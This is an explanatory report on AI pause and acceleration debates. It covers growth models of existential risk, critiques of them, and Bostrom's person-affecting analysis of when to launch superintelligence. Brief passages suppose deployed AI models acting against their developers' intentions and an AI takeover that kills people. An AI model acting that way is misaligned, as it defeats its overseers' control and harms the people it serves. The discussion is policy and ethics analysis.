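The safest pace is zero if s is zero, as in the models that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise. If s is positive, the safest pace is also positive, but it may be much slower than today's. With today's pace set at v = 1 and s at 0.1% per year, the safest pace is twice today's if experiments now add 0.025% per year, but less than a quarter of today's if they add 2% per year. Someone can therefore accept the paper's main result and still want technology to slow down a great deal.

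Government policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1. Once a society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), because the faster pace leads the planner to spend more on precautions. That limit is above 2 for the values of γ that economists usually find. But according to the draft, the model is biased towards this result because it lets one safety measure cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new pathogens works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

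### Pausing AI and slowing all technology

Some commentators treat the paper as a case against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by suggesting that slower AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM warns that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". In the model, 2PM's claim is true of a permanent halt to all technological progress. But an AI pause stops one technology, usually for a limited time, while biology and weapons research continue.

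In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out what a person would have to believe before the result gave them a reason to prefer faster AI:

1. AI will soon do or speed up research of every kind, so that slowing AI amounts to slowing all technology.
2. The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the pace of progress.
3. Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

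They add that the result has "no bearing" on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. The 2024 abstract likewise limits the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology speeds up together.

The first belief is already partly true, since scientists use AI in many fields. But a pause would leave existing models in use, and people made scientific progress before they had AI. If more capable AI would have supplied a quarter of all progress over the next decade, a ten-year pause would set technology back by two and a half years. On the simulation's figures, it would do about a quarter as much harm as a complete halt.

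This estimate assumes that the lost progress is an even mixture of helpful and harmful technology. A pause would do more harm if AI would mainly have helped defenders, and less if it would mainly have helped attackers. The growth model can't show which is more likely, because it combines every technology into a single number, A.

Catching up after a pause also changes the answer. If a compute overhang let AI jump to the level it would have reached without the pause, the world would have spent some years at a lower level of technology without losing any later progress. In the first case, that reduces total risk whenever the lower level is safer. In the third case, the jump could be very dangerous if ζ is above 1, because years of discoveries would arrive in a short time.

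Gan similarly divides AI risk into two parts. Any model already in use could act against its developers' intentions, and that danger builds up month by month. Training a stronger model adds a separate danger. A pause stops training but leaves existing models in use, so it would carry some risk even in a world with no nuclear weapons or pathogens. This remaining risk matters more if the models are more capable when the pause begins.

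What the model mostly leaves out is the main reason for pausing, which is to let safety research get ahead. The 2024 draft includes one example that comes close. Suppose safety measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology, so that

h = A / (1 + t)², with A = (1 + t)^k

Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. If technology stands still (k = 0), humanity has a 37% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows with the square root of time (k = ½), the chance is 14%, and if it grows in proportion to time or faster, the chance is zero. The units are arbitrary, but the ranking is the reverse of the first case, with standing still now the safest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a related conclusion, suggesting that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of developing protective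 technologies ahead of dangerous ones "could be quite valuable".

So the paper is a strong argument against stopping all technology for good, but it says much less about an AI pause.

### Whether risk follows technology or consumption

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the 2020 version of the paper, in which risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety goods. He thinks it is among the best arguments that risk will eventually fall. But he objects that most people who worry about extinction fear engineered pathogens and rogue AI, and that these dangers grow with knowledge, regardless of how much people consume. For example, a terrorist could use a new technique for making viruses even in a society that consumes little.

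Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the later model answers this criticism. In it, technology raises the hazard directly, and the hazard still rises and then falls. Their answer seems right, but the revised result still requires β to be larger than α, so it assumes that a society can always get enough safety by giving up enough consumption.

Thorstad has doubts about that too. Extra workers cannot stop a large asteroid without new technology to deflect it, and Ord and others worry that people could use the same technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth. If safety research often creates new dangers, spending more on it might not reduce the hazard. In the model, a world where β is no larger than α is doomed however fast it grows, unless consumption falls towards zero, but slower growth might make it last longer.

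Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote because the subject is too large for the paper. A commenter under Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's argument complained that AI is the main reason most people expect the dangerous period to end. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that the idea of an aligned AI that fixes everything forever is unproven. If AI ends the danger, growing wealth matters much less.

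### Whether governments would spend enough

The researcher Carl Shulman criticised the 2020 version for treating safety policy as though humanity made one sensible decision together. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Each country also suffers only part of the harm from a global disaster, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing one. Politicians focus on their own terms in office, and AI companies skimp on safety to keep up with rivals.

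The most serious objection to the second case is that policy may be far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the benefits of faster growth could then shrink or disappear. They cite a 2024 paper by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, which argues that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They reply that policy need not be optimal today. In their view, growth still helps if governments eventually put a reasonable value on safety, and slowing down lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh that benefit.

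The first case does not depend on good policy but gives no reason to expect safety, while the second gives a reason only if governments respond well. If they never responded, growth could be much more dangerous than standing still. If the simulation's hazard of 0.1% per year grew by 2% each year without limit, there would be an even chance of a catastrophe within about 135 years. If technology stood still at today's level, it would take about 690 years to reach the same chance.

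The failures Shulman describes would also make a pause harder to run. Governments too afraid of each other to disarm would have the same reason to cheat on an AI agreement, and politicians who neglect vaccines might neglect alignment research too.

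## Deaths from ageing and disease as a cost of delay

"Background risk" can also mean each person's risk of dying. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Over a ten-year pause, the natural risk of human extinction would be about 0.001%, but about 600 million people would die, most of them from ageing and disease. If an aligned superintelligence could have cured ageing and disease, many of those deaths would be due to the pause.

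How much deaths from ageing and disease matter as a cost of delay depends on whose lives count. Nick Bostrom has analysed the question in two ways, 23 years apart, and reached nearly opposite answers.

### If all future lives count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the vast number of people who could one day live happily across the reachable universe. Each year of delay in developing the technology to settle space means a year of those lives is never lived, which he considers an extremely large loss. Extinction would prevent all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would use up only a small part of the time available. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

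The 10-million-year figure counts only lost time and assumes that humanity survives the delay, so it doesn't by itself show that a pause of a few decades would do almost no harm. Even if nature were the only danger, at an extinction risk of one in a million per year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10 million years.

The acceptable delay is far shorter once the dangers of waiting are included. Suppose a delay would raise the chance that AI is aligned from 80% to 81%, and that aligned AI would end every other extinction risk. This gain would justify a delay of about 12,000 years at the natural extinction rate, but only about 14 years at the 0.09% per year that Ord's estimates imply. The 2003 argument gives a strong reason to value safety above speed, but it can't show that waiting is safe.

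The paper's title has added to the confusion. According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, the phrase usually means the loss if humanity never settles space, for instance because an asteroid kills everyone. That loss is a reason for caution, but Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from settling space late, which is a reason to move faster.

### Whether an AI takeover would waste the future

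Matthew Barnett, who worried in 2023 that a pause might never end, argues that the 2003 argument fits asteroids much better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas an AI that did so could settle space itself. If AIs can have experiences, their lives might be as valuable as human ones. Someone who counts all lives equally, whatever the species, would then have no obvious reason to treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future. Barnett compares such a takeover to one generation replacing another. He suspects that many people who use the 2003 argument to defend delay rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

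He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But that is a concern for people now alive, who also lose something if medical progress slows. He thinks that someone who puts the extinction risk from AI below about 15% has a personal interest in faster development, while someone who puts it above 50% should want delay.

Critics reply that AIs might not be conscious and probably wouldn't care about the things that make human lives good. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could just as easily turn out better than a human one, so people should suspend judgement.

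For this to cancel the 2003 argument, the two possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. If a future run by AIs were on average 90% as good as one run by humans, then by Bostrom's arithmetic, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth about a million years of delay. The objection is stronger once the dangers of waiting are included, because a pathogen that killed everyone would leave no successors. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the risk from everything else is Ord's 0.09%, the first year of waiting would not be worthwhile if the AI-run future were at least 96% as good, and few people who fear a takeover expect it to go that well.

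### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He had planned a second analysis to find the launch date with the least existential risk, but left it for future work that he says might never get done. His results therefore answer a different question from the break-even rule for human survival.

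His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. World life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
2. With aligned superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people of that age have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. At that rate, the average person would live for another 1,400 years.
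3. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If people could expect to live another 1,400 years after a successful launch of superintelligence, even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

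Bostrom does not describe a 97% risk as acceptable. He told a critic that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that it leaves out much that matters. One omission is the choice of launching later, when AI may be safer. In his next model, each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and the AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. He then adds three refinements:

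- **Discounting.** Many people care less about benefits that are further away. At 3% per year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33 and 40 expected years count as about 18, so there is much less to gain from the gamble.
- **Quality of life.** If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, there is more to gain.
- **Diminishing value.** Ten more years are worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot.

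The table adds these refinements one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's results. The top row, apart from the 97%, is an original calculation from his formulas.

| | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Also with life twice as good | Also with diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even risk, if the alternative is never to launch | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| Best wait if AI risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
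| Best wait if AI risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Best wait if AI risk is 50% and falls 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| Best wait if AI risk is 80% and falls 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

The 97% figure is the least robust number here, since an ordinary discount rate cuts it by more than half. The waits also vary widely when safety research is slow, but they vary less when it is faster, and most are then under fifteen years.

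These launches would still be very dangerous. In the last column, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 21%. When only human survival counted, the best wait with a 20% risk and similar progress was 30 years, at a hazard of 0.1% per year. In this model it is eight months, mainly because an individual's yearly risk of death is 25 times that hazard.

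### The real death rate

The constant 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are young enough that they will probably live for decades, so a short pause would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies.

Using today's death rate of about 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month wait to around ten years. This report's calculation uses the simplest version of the model, without discounting or improvements in quality of life. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but not by much over a decade.

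A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, waiting a year would mean up to 62 million deaths that an immediate successful launch would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. Waiting a year would therefore be better even for people now alive if safety research in that time reduced AI risk by a full percentage point, but probably worse for them if it reduced the risk by only half a point.

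### Who would gain from an early launch

Someone aged 85 may have only a few years left to benefit from advanced AI, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner.

Bostrom rejects the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, the best launch date would be much later, since the young would risk losing a normal lifespan for extra years of little value. He argues that long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

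One reader objected that hardly anyone treats extreme longevity as a goal, and that many people dislike the idea. The hospital study only partly answers this objection, because it shows that very old people want to keep living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for a chance to live to 1,400.

### Gains that depend on a few good outcomes

An average may not show the most likely outcome of a gamble. At the break-even risk of 97%, everyone dies immediately in 97 cases out of 100, but the long lives in the other three bring the average back to about 40 years.

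One of Bostrom's own footnotes allows the risk to be read as the share of humanity that a launch kills. A critic uses this to show that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The critic argues that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who could have children.

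Bostrom replied that his later models allow for diminishing value, and that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance. Some people also care about equality of outcomes, and the second deal leaves some people dead and the rest nearly immortal. These are fair reasons to distinguish the deals, but they don't make the first one attractive.

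The gains might also go to only a few of the people who survive. Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the longer life, and he sets aside the wider question of who would benefit from AI. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived another 40 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred received it, the break-even risk would fall to 25%.

Another critic thinks permanent servitude would be worse than death, and that a few powerful people could impose it on everyone else if they aligned a superintelligence to themselves. The model counts a failed launch as the end of life, with a value of zero, so it leaves out anything worse than death.

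### Caring about more than one's own survival

Jan Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis he had set aside. He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

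Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this view was a bad basis for decisions about all of society. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily. He expected nearly all of them to call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die sooner. Bostrom replied that governments still behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for the living than on preventing climate change, and they leave debts to their successors.

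Even a little concern for future people changes the best time to launch AI in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice was to launch after eight months, with an expected 1,120 years of life. People who accepted 1,008 years instead could wait 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this would cut the AI risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Across all the cases in the simplest timing model, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years, and giving up half of life expectancy delayed it by at least 28.

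This criticism is the most useful because it keeps Bostrom's assumptions and shows how much safer a modest sacrifice of time could make AI. It doesn't work if research achieves nothing, since no amount of delay would then make AI safer.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that waiting only postpones the benefits of superintelligence, while extinction would prevent them permanently. They propose a ban with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. In their plan, a team of people with genetically enhanced intelligence would help humanity build it safely.

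In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", one by one, of old age. For most people alive today, launching superintelligence in a hundred years would be no better than never launching it, because they would already be dead.

Yet if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk, Bostrom's simplest models support waiting. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. If it falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait about 36 years, or 97 years with 3% discounting. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer. The rest is about how to weigh the interests of people who would die during the wait. A 70-year-old might reasonably accept a risk that a 20-year-old would refuse, and no estimate of the AI risk can settle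 whose interests should prevail.

### Other ways to live longer

The number of deaths during a delay also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to survive a fifty-year wait, and it would add less to their risk of dying than a ten-year wait would today.

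He also models a sudden fall in the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence. In one case, the AI risk is 50% when the system is ready, and safety research is very fast at first but soon slows. The fall in the death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is about 15 years.

Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that one would greatly change his results. They suggested ordinary biotechnology, more specialised AI, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). This is a gap in the paper, because most of its results implicitly give these alternatives no chance of success, and even a modest chance would make waiting less harmful for younger people.

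Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a later launch. He thought that current freezing methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone would sign up. Anti-ageing treatments would be more popular, but progress has been slow and the treatments might be expensive. AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early.

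He added that longer lives would not remove the danger of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the wait. Such a disaster could kill most of the people whose interests he was counting, even if humanity eventually recovered. But if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he thought even someone who cared only about people now alive would favour a much slower approach to AI.
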